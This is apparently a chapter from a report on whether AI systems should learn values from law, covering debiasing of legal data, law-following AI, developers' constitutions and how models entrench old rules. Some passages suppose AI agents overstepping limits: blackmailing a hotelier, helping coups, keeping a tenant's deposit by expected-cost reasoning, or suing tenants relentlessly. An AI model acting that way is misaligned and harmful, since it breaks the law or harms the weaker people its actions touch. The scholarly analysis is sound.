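Where the law itself is harsh, a developer can still help without misstating it. The chatbot could have told the California tenant that she had five court days, that she could lose the case if she missed the deadline, and that she should call a legal aid office the same day. That answer would not make the rule fairer, but it would give her a better chance of meeting the deadline.

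### Which kinds of unequal power the methods reach

These methods were mostly designed for groups that a text names, so they work best against explicit exclusion and its traces in language. For comparison, the table also includes changing the law.

| Method | Explicit exclusion | Facially neutral rules | Unequal access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Removes hateful text, but also cases that ended unjust laws | No | No |
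| Subtracting a direction | Weakens some associations with group words | No | No |
| Group-robust training | Sometimes evens out errors between groups | No | No |
| Redacting or labeling documents | Yes, once the law has rejected the rule | Only clauses that the law already treats as void | No |
| Changing the law | Yes | Yes | Partly |

A filter for offensive language will not catch a facially neutral rule that favors the more powerful party. For example, an opinion that lets an insurer reject every claim made after 60 days contains no slur, and it may not mention that the insurer is richer than its customers.

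Subtracting the direction between two words suits "he" and "she" better than "landlord" and "tenant", because a person's sex is irrelevant to most legal rules, whereas housing law is about the difference between landlords and tenants. Swapping "he" and "she" throughout an opinion usually leaves the law in it unchanged, but swapping "landlord" and "tenant" reverses who owes rent and who can evict.

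Group-robust training keeps the parties' roles but learns from outcomes that legal rules have already shaped. If many eviction cases end in default because tenants miss a short deadline to answer, an accurate model will predict those defaults. Making the model equally accurate for tenants with and without lawyers doesn't change the deadline. To correct for its effect, the developer would need to know how the cases would have ended under a fair deadline, which court records don't show. People also disagree about what a fair deadline would be.

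Debiasing methods cannot correct for unequal access because they work on existing text. When a retailer settles 45 strong claims and fights five, a developer can give the five extra weight in training. But the developer needs to know about the other 45 to choose the right weight, and the model still has only five examples to learn from.

Changing the law has a wider effect than debiasing a model. When California doubled the time tenants have to respond to an eviction suit, the change applied to every tenant in the state, including those who still had to find a lawyer.

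Document searches can help remove some facially neutral terms if the law has already rejected them. A detector like Santa Clara County's could find the clauses in Philadelphia leases that free landlords from liability for negligence, and a lawyer could have them struck out because Pennsylvania courts almost never enforce them. The detector could just as easily find the clauses that waive a tenant's right to notice before eviction, but those are probably valid, so the lawyer would have no legal ground for removing them.

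## Whether law can tell an AI system what to value

A clause that waives a tenant's right to notice before eviction is probably valid in Pennsylvania, and a chatbot should say so if the tenant asks. But that doesn't mean a chatbot should learn from such clauses how much notice a tenant deserves. Some researchers nevertheless want AI systems to take their values from law. Their argument is serious because the values have to come from somewhere, and the other possible sources have problems too.

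### The argument for law

The fullest version is by John Nay (2023), in *Law Informs Code*. Most research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on human goals and values, deals with one system and one user. Nay warns that success at this alone could make things worse for everyone else, since a perfectly obedient system might serve a small group of powerful people. His argument goes roughly like this:

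1. An AI system that affects many people needs a source of values that those people share.
2. Law made by legitimate procedures combines people's values better than surveys, examples that people have labeled as ethical or unethical, or the beliefs of AI developers.
3. AI models can extract those values from legal text.
4. So law should be the main source of an AI system's social values.

Nay gives ethics a secondary role. He argues that philosophers have no theory precise enough to build into software, no court to settle their disagreements and no agreed way to amend a theory when opinion changes. He also argues that companies want to avoid lawsuits, so they are more likely to adopt AI that follows the law than AI that does good at the expense of profit.

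Nay concedes that law partly reflects "historically contingent political power" and so combines citizens' preferences imperfectly. He claims only that law, "if properly parsed", is the most legitimate source available.

An AI agent needs limits that don't come from its user. *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (Boeglin, 2026) gives the example of someone asking ChatGPT to book a hotel room, when it could get a lower price by blackmailing the hotelier. But the limits could come from more than one source. A commenter who debated Nay online suggested that an advanced system could form its own picture of human values from law, fiction and direct observation.

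In *Aligning AI Agents with Humans through Law as Information*, a later version of the argument, Nay accepts that developers will also need ethics where the law is silent or prejudiced. This is a large concession, because developers need a standard to judge which parts of the law are prejudiced. Sometimes a higher law supplies that standard, as the US Constitution did when the Supreme Court struck down bans on interracial marriage. But the Court relied on an amendment ratified in 1868. In 1857, when it held that Black Americans could not be citizens, someone relying on law alone would have had no higher law to appeal to.

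### Do statutes reflect what people want?

Nay argues that statutes are better evidence than polls, relying on the legal scholar Richard McAdams. Legislators can lose their jobs if they misjudge the public, so a statute works like a summary of all the polls they looked at, weighted by how much they trusted each one. Polls are rarely local and cover only mainstream issues, and their results depend heavily on how the questions are worded.

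However, a legislator risks her job only over issues that voters notice. Probably few Californians changed their vote over how many days a tenant had to answer an eviction suit, but landlords' associations had an obvious interest in the deadline. Pollsters ignore such rules for much the same reason. Statutes are therefore probably a worse guide to public opinion on technical rules, where there is no other evidence of it, than on prominent issues, where polls already exist. Even on prominent issues, the studies of American policy leave it unclear how much average citizens' views count when affluent people disagree with them.

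A statute is also evidence of opinion at the time it passed. Nay reasonably suggests that newer laws may be better evidence of present attitudes, but legislatures leave most old rules in place without voting on them again.

Much of the text in a typical legal corpus was never put to a vote. Company filings, for example, make up nearly three-quarters of the text in KL3M. Nay wants AI systems to learn how to interpret a user's instructions from contracts, and what society values from public law. But pre-training doesn't separate contracts from public law, so a landlord's waiver of notice and the statute that requires notice shape the same weights.

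Nay claimed that courts test law, while nobody tests ethics. A commenter in the online debate replied that these tests take place inside the legal system, which unjust power has distorted, for example by keeping people from voting. The commenter added that developers have access only to law as it exists, not to an idealized democratic version of it.

The reply is a good one, as a figure from Boeglin illustrates. He argues that lawyers agree about what is legal far more than people agree about what is ethical, and notes that appeals courts affirm over 90% of federal trial court decisions. Some of that agreement exists because appeals judges defer to trial judges on many questions. But even if all of it were genuine, agreement about what the law is would not be evidence that the law is fair. Until 2025, for example, any judge in California would have agreed that a tenant had five court days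 to answer an eviction suit, whether or not five days was fair.

Nay thought the disagreement came down to whether a law is legitimate because a democratic government imposed it, and he thinks it is. But "legitimate" can mean that people have a reason to accept a decision, or that the decision is probably right, and his argument depends on the second meaning. A voter whose candidate loses a fair election should accept the result, but she has no reason to conclude that her views were wrong. Similarly, a democratic vote may give a tenant a reason to respect the deadline without giving an AI system a reason to consider the deadline a good one.

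Boeglin limits his claim about legitimacy to democratic countries. He sees it as an advantage that developers could adapt an AI system to each country's law, but admits it is concerning that AI could absorb the values of countries that embrace discrimination.

### What a rule reveals about values

Some statutes express a value fairly clearly. Nay mentions laws against firing workers for being gay and the Endangered Species Act, which many people see as a statement about how humans should relate to nature. In both cases, the legislature debated the value openly.

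The values behind most rules are harder to infer. Lawmakers could write the same five-day deadline because they want landlords to get their property back quickly, because they want cheap courts, or because they never thought about tenants.

Public spending is also an unclear guide to what society values. Boeglin suggests that an AI system could learn from spending laws that society values local sports teams more than local graffiti artists, since governments subsidize the teams. Society may indeed value the teams more, but a team's owner may also stand to gain hundreds of millions of dollars from a new stadium, while each taxpayer loses very little. Olson expected the small group to win in this situation. A model that took the subsidy as a sign of public values could be learning which group lobbied more effectively.

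Legal texts also contain criticism of unfair deals. Boeglin cites *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Co.*, a 1965 case about a store in Washington, D.C., that sold furniture to poor customers on credit. Under its contracts, a customer who missed a payment on one item could lose everything she had bought there over the years. Such terms were not unusual, but the court held that judges could refuse to enforce a contract this one-sided. A model trained only on the store's contracts would learn that the term was normal, while one also trained on the opinion could learn the arguments against it. Both views are in the legal record, so the developer still has to decide which the model should adopt.

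Nay proposes that researchers weight areas of law by how well each expresses people's current views, and make allowance for historical injustices that have kept some areas out of date. But researchers cannot set those weights without knowing people's current views from another source, most likely surveys. If surveys are good enough to correct the law, it is hard to dismiss them as an inferior source.

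Even a model that extracted these values perfectly might not act on them. The commenter who debated Nay saw this as the real danger, because an advanced AI system will probably understand what humans want but may not care. This problem arises with any source of values, so it isn't a reason to prefer another source to law. But it means that better legal knowledge alone won't make a system safe.

### A thousand judges

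A different argument applies to precedent, which no legislature voted on. Many judges have considered the same question over the years, so the rule they settled on may be wiser than one that any single judge would have made. Landes and Posner rely on this idea when they refer to the accumulated experience of many judges.

The French philosopher Condorcet worked out the mathematics in 1785. Suppose 1,001 judges each decide a question that has one right answer and one wrong one. They decide independently, and each has a probability *p* of being right. The probability that the majority is right is

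*P* = Σ C(1001, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰¹⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 501 to 1,001

where C(1001, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* judges out of 1,001. If *p* is 55%, each judge is only slightly better than a coin toss, but the majority is right about 99.9% of the time.

Now suppose the judges share a prejudice, such as a tendency to disbelieve women, which lowers *p* to 45% in cases that depend on a woman's testimony. The majority is then wrong in about 99.9% of those cases. A single judge with this prejudice would be wrong in 55% of them, so pooling the decisions makes the result much worse. The same 1,001 judges could be almost infallible on contracts between merchants, so their good record there would be no guide to their rulings on women's testimony.

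Precedent also makes judges less independent, because its purpose is to have later judges follow earlier ones. Suppose only eleven of the 1,001 judges think the question through, and ninety others follow each of the eleven. If each of the eleven has a 55% chance of being right, the majority is right only 63% of the time. A legal corpus would still contain 1,001 opinions.

Real judges fall in between. They distinguish earlier cases, criticize them and sometimes overrule them. The argument is strongest where courts reached the same rule independently, as English and American judges seem to have done with the rule about wills in *Gannaway*. It is weakest where a repeat player chose which cases the judges saw. The judges who ruled on late insurance claims could all have reasoned well and still produced a harsh rule, because the insurer had already paid the customers with the best excuses.

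### Are the alternatives any better?

The radical objection is that law contains inequality and also makes it look legitimate. Boeglin, citing the critical legal scholar Duncan Kennedy, describes it as the charge that law is unrepresentative even in democracies and reinforces the existing distribution of power and wealth. Hale's account of wages suggests how this might work, since people tend to see a free bargain and overlook the legal rules behind it. An AI system that learned to regard those rules as society's shared values might tell a low-paid worker that her wage is fair because she agreed to it.

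One of Boeglin's two replies is that if the law is unjust, the remedy is to reform it for everyone, and it isn't clear why AI should follow different rules from people. This is a persuasive argument about obedience, but people don't take all their values from the law they obey. A landlord can comply with every housing statute and still think that some of them are too hard on tenants, or too soft. An AI system that valued whatever the law allowed would therefore be following a different rule from people.

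He also replies that the alternatives are worse. American democracy has gerrymandered districts, presidents who lost the popular vote and an unelected Supreme Court, but Boeglin thinks these defects "pale in comparison" with those of other sources of values. Developers are a small, unelected and mostly well-paid group. The people who label examples of good and bad behavior follow the instructions of whoever pays them. Surveys may pick up expectations that unfair contracts have created, as Arbel and Hoffman pointed out.

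Every source is skewed, but in different ways, and a developer can use more than one. A well-run survey counts a tenant and a landlord equally, which a statute may not do. But legislators hear evidence about costs that people answering a survey may never consider. If the statute gives tenants five days and most people, landlords included, think two weeks would be fair, a developer should hesitate to treat the deadline as a shared value. Where the sources agree, as they do about blackmailing hoteliers, it matters little which one the developer uses.

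### Obeying the law without learning values from it

Several researchers who also want AI systems to take guidance from law ask for less than Nay does. Cullen O'Keefe has long argued for law-following AI, meaning systems that rigorously comply with a defined set of human laws. In a 2025 article, O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues argued that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should be loyal to the people they work for, but only within the law. Such an agent would refuse an illegal order but would not need to believe the law was good.

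Designing AI systems to follow the law could protect weaker people from stronger ones. A ruler who wants to arrest the opposition has always needed soldiers and officials to do it, and some of them may refuse. If AI agents replace them, the ruler's orders will meet less resistance unless the agents refuse illegal orders too. Kolt and colleagues argue that designing AI systems to comply with the law could help prevent AI-enabled coups. Thompson made a similar point about 18th-century England, where the law sometimes restrained the people who made it.

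The details of a procedure for following the law affect who benefits from it. Boeglin reprints one that O'Keefe sketched in 2022. The system takes no action that is clearly illegal. If an action may be illegal, the system asks a human or AI adviser about the expected legal consequences and weighs them against the benefit to its user before deciding.

Suppose a landlord's AI assistant is deciding whether to keep a departing tenant's $1,000 deposit. There is a 50% chance that keeping it is illegal, in which case a court would order the landlord to pay $3,000 if the tenant sued. If the tenant is a company with lawyers that is certain to sue, the expected cost of keeping the deposit is $1,500, so the assistant returns it. If the tenant is a cleaner with only a 10% chance of suing, the expected cost is $150, so the assistant keeps her deposit, even though the same law applies to her.

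A developer could avoid this by having the system assume that everyone with a claim will sue. The expected cost would then be $1,500 for the cleaner too, and she would get her deposit back.

The same problem affects Boeglin's answer to the worry that AI systems can't check hundreds of thousands of laws before every action. He suggests that they could concentrate on regularly enforced laws with meaningful penalties. This is practical, and many businesses do it. But legal experts told the World Bank that laws on women's economic opportunity are on average only half enforced, and most people on low incomes get little or no legal help. A system that concentrated on enforced laws would take the rights of people without lawyers less seriously.

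### Law as a coach

Boeglin calls his proposal legal alignment. He says earlier writers mostly saw law as an umpire that penalizes bad behavior by AI, whereas he would also use it as a coach. He divides alignment into four problems: keeping a system under control, deciding whom it should serve, working out what that person wants, and giving it a sense of ethics. Only the last is directly about values. For the others, he draws on the rules that govern human agents, such as the duty not to profit secretly at a client's expense. An AI assistant that followed this rule would not book a worse hotel to earn its developer a higher commission.

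These rules could help people who have never had an agent of their own. A tenant with a loyal and competent AI assistant would be better off than one who had only the landlord's form to read.

But the landlord can have an assistant too, and sometimes only the stronger side has one. Boeglin describes a chatbot on the website of the makeup brand Iconic London that offered to haggle with customers over the price. He expects it to serve mainly the company, as a human salesperson would. The arrangement is lawful, but it gives the company another advantage as a repeat player, because it can improve its chatbot over thousands of negotiations while each customer haggles once.

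Boeglin admits that law leaves many ethical questions open. On those questions, an AI system might look for principles behind the rules, fall back on an ethical theory or leave the decision to a human. In the last case, it would often follow the views of its user or the company that deployed it, so whoever controls the system would also control how it behaves on those questions.

### Law as a lower bound

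Kolt and colleagues argue that complying with the law is necessary but not sufficient for safe and ethical AI, because law covers only a small part of what a community values. They also warn against overly rigid compliance. People sometimes have good reason to break the law, as in a medical emergency or civil disobedience, and AI systems that never resisted it could cause problems of their own.

Kolt and colleagues say that a robustly aligned system must clearly not comply with plainly unjust laws, such as those that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They distinguish these from laws that are not explicitly immoral but reflect or amplify existing inequalities and differences in power, such as a tax law that mainly harms a minority too weak to challenge it through democratic means. They don't say what an AI system should do about such a law, but they warn that AI might magnify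 the bias as well as mirror it.

They also see dangers in the obvious solution of letting AI systems choose which laws to follow. This could make the law less certain and less equally applied, and in time erode the rule of law. The warning is strong. If two chatbots disagreed about the fairness of the eviction deadline, two tenants in the same building could get different treatment, and neither would have voted for the company that made the choice. The choice could also go against tenants, since a system free to ignore unfair laws might decide that rent control is unfair to landlords.

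The distinction between plainly unjust laws and merely unequal ones is useful, but nobody can draw it from law alone. Almost everyone today considers racial slavery plainly unjust, yet in 1860 the judges in *Gannaway* treated the fate of Amy and her children as an ordinary question about a will. A system that had learned what counts as plainly unjust from judicial opinions of that time would probably not have included slavery. Kolt and colleagues suggest international human rights law as a possible outside standard.

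The idea of a lower bound works better than it might seem for laws that merely favor the stronger side, because many such laws permit something without requiring it. A Philadelphia landlord whose lease waives notice may sue the morning after finding a dog, but no law requires him to. An insurer may reject a late claim from a customer who was in the hospital, but it may also pay. An AI system can therefore obey all these rules without learning that the harsh option is right, but if it took its values from law, it might read permission as approval.

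A lower bound doesn't prevent harsh treatment either. Kolt and colleagues point out that lawmakers wrote most laws expecting people to enforce them only some of the time. A human landlord may overlook a rent payment that is two days late because suing is a nuisance. An AI agent could send every notice and file every suit on the first day the law allows, with almost no effort. It would break no law, but tenants would be worse off than with a human landlord under the same rules.

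### What developers take from law

In its original constitution for Claude, from 2023, Anthropic used legal texts as a direct source of values. A model compared two possible answers and picked the one that better fitted a principle from the constitution, and Anthropic then trained Claude to produce answers like those picked. Principles based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights favored answers that supported freedom and equality. Under one of them, the model picked the answer that discriminated least on several grounds, including property, which most bias tests of legal models leave out. Principles based on Apple's terms of service covered matters such as other people's private information.

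The two sources had very different claims to legitimacy. In 1948 the United Nations General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions, although most of Africa was under colonial rule and had no vote. Apple's customers had no say in its terms of service. Anthropic said it used Apple's terms because the Declaration's drafters could not have foreseen problems such as data privacy and online impersonation.

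Anthropic also chose what to take from each text. It drew on Apple's terms of service for ideas about privacy and harmful content, and left out the parts that limit what Apple owes its customers. That was surely the right decision, but nothing in the contract justified it, so Anthropic must already have had some idea of which values were good.

The original constitution gave too little guidance on what to do when values conflict, as Kolt and colleagues point out. The 2026 revision, which dropped both sources, is intended to give more. Under it, the rule of law is one consideration among many, and Claude should not help anyone seize power illegitimately, even where existing law might fail to prevent it.

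OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, uses law mainly as a limit on that behavior. It requires models to comply with applicable laws and sets out a "chain of command" for resolving conflicting instructions. Its guidance on fairness consists of a few short scenarios, which Kolt and colleagues contrast with the detail of case law.

Legal categories also shape the filters that check a model's inputs and outputs. Llama Guard, Meta's safety filter, uses a list of hazards that includes violent crime, defamation and intellectual property. Owners of valuable copyrights usually have lawyers to defend them, and intellectual property has its own category, but the list has none for tenants' rights or unpaid wages.

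So the best-known developers now use law mostly to set limits, and they write the values themselves. This avoids some of the inequality in legal texts, but Nay's complaint still applies because the public has little say in what the companies write.

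## Learning from law without fixing past inequalities in place

A developer who takes values from law, even just to set limits, also takes in rules that reflect who had power when lawmakers wrote them. This creates a danger of entrenchment, because a system that keeps reproducing a past distribution of power makes it harder to change.

Both halves of that definition matter. A chatbot that still gives one California tenant the old five-day deadline for answering an eviction suit has made a mistake, but this alone is not entrenchment. It becomes entrenchment if thousands of tenants get the same answer and give up on the sixth day, because the reform then achieves less than it would have without the chatbot. Correctly describing the five-day deadline in 2024, when it was still the law, did not by itself entrench it, since tenants who know about a rule are better placed to campaign against it.

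### Three routes to entrenchment

A model can entrench old law because its training data stops at a fixed date, because it favors whatever rule appears most often, or because its own output becomes training data for later models.

The fixed date is the easiest problem to measure. A German tenant who objects to an eviction on grounds of hardship once had to send a signed letter, but since January 1, 2025, an email has been enough. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tested models on 115 questions about amendments like this one, which were too recent to be in the models' training data. Without outside sources, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right result in 40% of cases and never got the reasoning fully right. Many of the questions had a yes-or-no answer, so 40% is worse than guessing. The score makes sense if the model was applying the old law, because the amendments had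 changed the result for every question in the test.

Law changes often enough for this to matter. *NitiBench+* (2026) found that most Thai court decisions in its data cite law that has since changed, and that one in six Administrative Court judgments cites a repealed act.

How often a rule appears in the training data is a separate problem. Even when the data include a reform, a model can still lean toward the old rule because it appears more often, as models leaned toward majority rules in Doyle and Tucker's experiment.

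Feedback begins when people use a model to write contracts, opinions or statutes. Two-thirds of the private leases in the Philadelphia study have a clause that waives or shortens the tenant's notice before eviction. Suppose a chatbot drafts half of next year's leases and always includes such a clause because it is the usual term, while the other half include it at the current rate. The share of leases with the clause would rise from 67% to about 84%, and to about 92% if the same thing happened the year after, even though no landlord wanted the clause more than before.

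Nobody seems to have measured this loop in law, but there is related evidence. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) found that diversity in people's conversations with chatbots dropped suddenly, and stayed lower, after new versions of GPT came out, though other things, such as who was using the chatbots, may have changed at the same time. *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026) found that training a model on AI-written reviews of scientific papers made its judgments more uniform, and more so if its predecessor had also trained on such reviews. Earlier exposure had no consistent effect when the next round of training used only official reviews, so a steady supply of human text may help. However, *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) points out that AI-written text is still hard to detect and exclude.

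Using several models may not break the loop. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites research in which different models gave strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) raises the possibility that an AI agent drafting legislation and another writing court opinions share the same underlying model. The court would then be a weaker check on the legislature, because both could make the same mistakes.

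### When the old rule outnumbers the new one

Suppose a state's highest court ruled in 1990 that notice given to an insurer after 60 days is always too late. In 2024 it overruled that decision, and late notice now matters only if the delay harmed the insurer. Courts in the state publish ten opinions a year on late notice. By the end of 2026, a legal corpus contains 340 opinions that apply the old rule and 20 that apply the new one.

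A model that simply followed these frequencies would give the old rule a probability of about 94%. If a customer who has just spent three months in the hospital asks whether she can still claim, she will get a no from a program that picks the most likely answer. The new rule will not appear as often as the old one until 2058. In general, if courts publish at a steady rate, an overruled doctrine remains in the majority for as many years as it was in force.

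It could take even longer. Opinions that apply the new rule often add another mention of the old one by explaining that it no longer applies. If the new rule is clear, insurers will also pay more of these claims without a lawsuit, so courts will write fewer opinions about it.

A developer could count each new opinion 17 times to balance them against the older ones, but would first have to know which opinions state which rule. A capable model may not need this weighting, because it can learn what "overruled" means and discount the older cases itself.

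### Do models recognize overruled precedents?

Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested this on 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases. They gave each model the full text of an opinion that explicitly overruled an earlier case and asked which case it had overruled. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time and GPT-5 71%. Three other models did much worse.

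| Date of the overruling decision | Pairs of cases | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1810–1881 | 17 | 35% | 65% |
| 1882–1953 | 65 | 54% | 72% |
| 1954–2025 | 154 | 82% | 75% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the weaker results on old cases to training data made up mostly of modern legal text. The earliest group has only 17 pairs, so Gemini's decline amounts to one or two cases, but GPT-5's decline is large. Under the strict scoring, a model that named only one of two overruled cases got no credit.

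The models also struggled when the researchers named both cases and asked whether one had overruled the other. The correct answer to these questions was always yes, but GPT-5 answered no 55 times, and Gemini answered "unknown" 131 times. Both models correctly rejected every question that had an earlier case overruling a later one, so they could account for chronology.

These models date from 2025, and current ones may well do better. The test also measures how well a model reads an opinion it is given, whereas the hospital patient's chatbot may be working from memory. *Large Legal Fictions* (2024) tested memory by asking models what year a case was overruled, including cases that no court had overruled. For statutes, *CALRK-Bench* (2026) cites an earlier study, LawShift, which found that models often failed to adjust their judgments after a revision. *CALRK-Bench* also notes that most legal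 benchmarks assume a fixed rule, so a model can score well on them without detecting changes in the law.

### Why judges can depart from precedent

A judge who thinks a precedent is wrong can look for a relevant difference between the cases, read the earlier ruling narrowly or, if her court has the authority, overrule it. Caputo's *Alignment as Jurisprudence* notes that in 2022 the US Supreme Court called following precedent a "norm but not an inexorable command". Judges need this freedom because, as the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued, people who write rules cannot foresee every situation or know exactly what they will want when a new one arises.

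*The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors* (Valvoda, Thompson and colleagues, 2024) uses this point to argue against replacing judges with models trained on past judgments. Judges in common-law countries make law as well as apply it, because later courts must follow their decisions. Making law well requires moral and political judgment about what society needs now. A model trained on past judgments will tend to reflect the past, and its dataset may not even record that a higher court reversed a decision.

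Valvoda and colleagues also raise objections that would apply even to a model that did the job perfectly. Judges work separately and can check one another, whereas a single system would concentrate their power. A fast system could apply a bad new precedent widely before anyone could challenge it. Judges also have to live under the rules they make, while the people who run the software would be less exposed to its decisions.

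The claim that such models look backward needs some qualification, because past judgments include cases in which courts overruled precedents, and a model could learn from these how judges depart from precedent. But it would learn when earlier judges thought a departure was justified, which may not be a good guide to when one is justified now. The paper's criticism that models cannot give reasons for their decisions is also out of date, although the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its answer.

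*Judge AI* provides evidence that a model can apply the law more consistently than judges do. This does not defeat the argument, because courts would have changed far fewer unjust precedents if every judge had been like that model. The paper concludes that whether AI replaces judges may depend less on progress in AI than on old disputes in legal philosophy.

One compromise is to automate the lower courts and keep human judges for appeals. The law could still develop, but only through cases that somebody appealed. An insurer can pay for an appeal, while a tenant with a good argument for changing the law often can't.

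### A seamstress's wages

Avoiding entrenchment requires a standard for deciding which old rules should be kept. A hypothetical case can show where such a standard could come from. An AI developer in New York in 1855 has today's technology and every law report of the time. A married seamstress has saved $200 from her wages, and her husband has taken it to pay his debts.

At common law a wife's earnings belonged to her husband. Wealthy fathers could use a trust to keep a daughter's inheritance from her husband, and an 1848 statute let New York wives keep property they had owned before marriage, but neither helped a woman whose only property was her pay. The developer's model should tell the seamstress that she has no legal claim to her wages, because that is true, but it is difficult to stop the model from also learning that her husband *ought* to have them.

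### Updating the model as the law changes

Kolt and colleagues consider it an advantage that law updates "automatically" as legislatures amend it and courts reinterpret it. Models don't, so developers have to update them. *Predicting Court Decisions for Alimony* (2020), which describes a French model, recommended regularly adding new decisions so that the model would not fix past practice in place. It gave the example of same-sex marriage, which France legalized in 2013.

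Giving a model the right text works better than relying on its memory. Prior and colleagues used software to find the date of the events in each question and give the model only the versions of the statute in force then. The share of results ChatGPT-5.1 got right rose from 40% to 83%, though its reasoning was fully correct in only about half of the cases. With an ordinary web search, it got 47% right.

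Deleting the old law would be a mistake. As *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) explains, the law in force when something happened usually still governs it after a reform. In 2017, for example, Germany began to let police order blood tests for drunk driving without a judge's approval. A driver tested five months earlier needs a lawyer or chatbot that knows the old rule.

The outside standard here is whatever lawmakers last decided, so it is chosen by the voters and politicians of the day. In 1855 those voters and politicians were all men, and the developer would have had no reform to add. In 1860 New York gave wives ownership of their earnings from work on their own account, but courts read the statute narrowly. In *Birkbeck v. Ackroyd* (1878), the state's highest court let a husband collect the wages his wife had earned in a mill, because nothing showed that she had meant to keep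 them separate. A model trained on both the statute and later opinions would have learned much of the old rule along with the new one.

### Reading law in its best moral light

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that judges could find better principles within existing law. Caputo describes Dworkin's method as two tests. A judge first discards any interpretation that doesn't fit most of the important precedents. From the remaining interpretations, she chooses the one that shows the community's law in its best moral light.

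Dworkin also allowed judges to treat some precedents as mistakes. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he argued that a mistaken precedent may keep its force on the exact point it decided but lose its power to influence other cases. A judge can't call every case she dislikes a mistake, because her theory still has to explain most of the law.

In the seamstress's case, one theory is that marriage makes the husband the owner of whatever his wife earns. Another is that people own what they earn unless they give it away. The second fits the law on men and unmarried women, and the spirit of the 1848 statute. But a judge who adopted it would have to treat a long line of decisions on wives' wages as mistakes, so in 1855 it might well have failed the test of fit. If it passed, the judge would still have to think it morally better than the first theory before adopting it.

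For Dworkin, that choice depends on the judge's own sense of justice and on the views of the political community, and the judge decides between them when they conflict. A developer could write "prefer the more just interpretation" into a model's principles. But Caputo points out that a model given this principle takes the meaning of "justice" from how the word is used in its training data. A model trained on the law reports of 1855 would judge the rule partly by the standards of the men who made it.

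Better standards existed at the time. In 1848 the women's rights convention at Seneca Falls, New York, complained that man had taken from woman "all right in property, even to the wages she earns". Training a model only on court opinions would probably leave this complaint out.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that broad moral principles give judges too much freedom. His example, which Caputo discusses, is *Buck v. Bell* (1927), in which Justice Holmes relied on the general public welfare to approve compulsory sterilization. Sunstein prefers that judges reason from one concrete case to the next. That method might have restrained Holmes, but it would not have helped the seamstress, because in the cases most like hers, courts gave wives' wages to their husbands.

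### Distrusting laws that burden excluded groups

John Hart Ely, another American legal scholar, wanted judges to look at how a law came about instead of asking whether it was just. In *Democracy and Distrust* (1980), he argued that courts should mostly leave questions of value to elected legislatures, but should step in when those in power have shut others out of politics or when prejudice leads a majority to disregard a minority's interests.

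This works well for the seamstress, who could not have voted in New York until 1917. Ely thought that courts could strike down old laws that burdened women, which would make a legislature that women had helped elect reconsider the question. A developer could similarly have a model treat rules as weaker evidence of shared values if they were made before the people they burden could vote.

The outside standard is a fair political process, but someone has to decide who counts as excluded. In 1820 the philosopher James Mill argued that women did not need the vote because their fathers or husbands already represented their interests. A developer in 1855 who agreed with Mill would have found nothing wrong with the rule about wages. Deciding what counts as a burden is also a moral question. Defenders of the old marriage law said it protected wives by making husbands support them.

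Ely's approach is also less useful today against rules that are neutral on their face. California's tenants, for example, could vote the whole time the five-day deadline was in force. Their problem was closer to the one Olson described, in which a large, scattered group loses to a small, organized one. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman criticized Ely's approach on similar grounds in 1985, arguing that scattered groups may need more protection than close-knit minorities, who can organize more easily.

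### Filtering by human rights

International human rights law is clearer on this point. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone the right to own property and gives spouses equal rights during marriage, so a filter based on it would reject the rule about the seamstress's wages.

Governments chose this standard in 1948. The developer in 1855 could have used the French Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789, but France had since adopted the Napoleonic Code, which required wives to obey their husbands. Such a filter catches injustices that governments have already agreed to condemn. If people in 2100 are ashamed of something the law now permits, today's human rights texts may not cover it.

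Human rights can also protect the stronger party. In 2006, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Poland's rent control system violated landlords' property rights. The court may have been right, but an AI developer who expected a human rights filter to always favor tenants would be mistaken.

*Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026) raises the broader problem that every charge of bias assumes some standard of fairness. A model may regularly appeal to rights and equality because certain kinds of text are overrepresented in its training data, or because its developers trained it to. Neuman concludes that calling such a model unbiased would treat one moral outlook as the neutral standard for judging all others. That outlook may still be right, and it is hard to defend taking the seamstress's wages, but a developer who uses a human rights filter should present it as a moral choice.

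### Learning from the direction of reform

A model could also learn from how values have changed and try to anticipate future changes. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a test of this idea, *ProgressGym*, from nine centuries of text, including Pile of Law. They trained separate models on each century's writing to stand in for the people of that time. They tried several ways of aligning another model with these stand-ins, one century after another, and scored how close its values came to those of later centuries.

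The simplest method was to follow current values. A second assumed that values would keep changing at the latest rate, and a third also accounted for whether change was speeding up. For instance, if support for letting wives keep their wages went from 10% to 30% to 60%, the second method would predict 90% next and the third would predict 100%.

The straight-line forecast never gave the best result. Following current values did best with one training technique, and the third method did best with another. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory and acknowledge that their historical models reflect the values of past centuries only to a limited extent. With one step per century, there are also very few steps to learn a trend from.

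This test uses people's later beliefs as its outside standard, so a model scores higher the closer it comes to them. Qiu and colleagues wanted to avoid assuming in advance which direction was right, but treating later values as better is also an assumption, and it is sometimes wrong. Black men in the American South won the vote after the Civil War, and most had lost it in practice by the early 1900s. A forecast made in 1900 by extending that trend would have been in the wrong direction.

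In 1855 reform was moving in the seamstress's favor, but the same trend had also given some white women firmer ownership of human beings. Mississippi passed one of the first American statutes on wives' property in 1839, and four of its five sections were about enslaved people. A model can't learn from that statute which part of it was progress unless it already has a view about slavery.

### Learning from dissents and rewritten judgments

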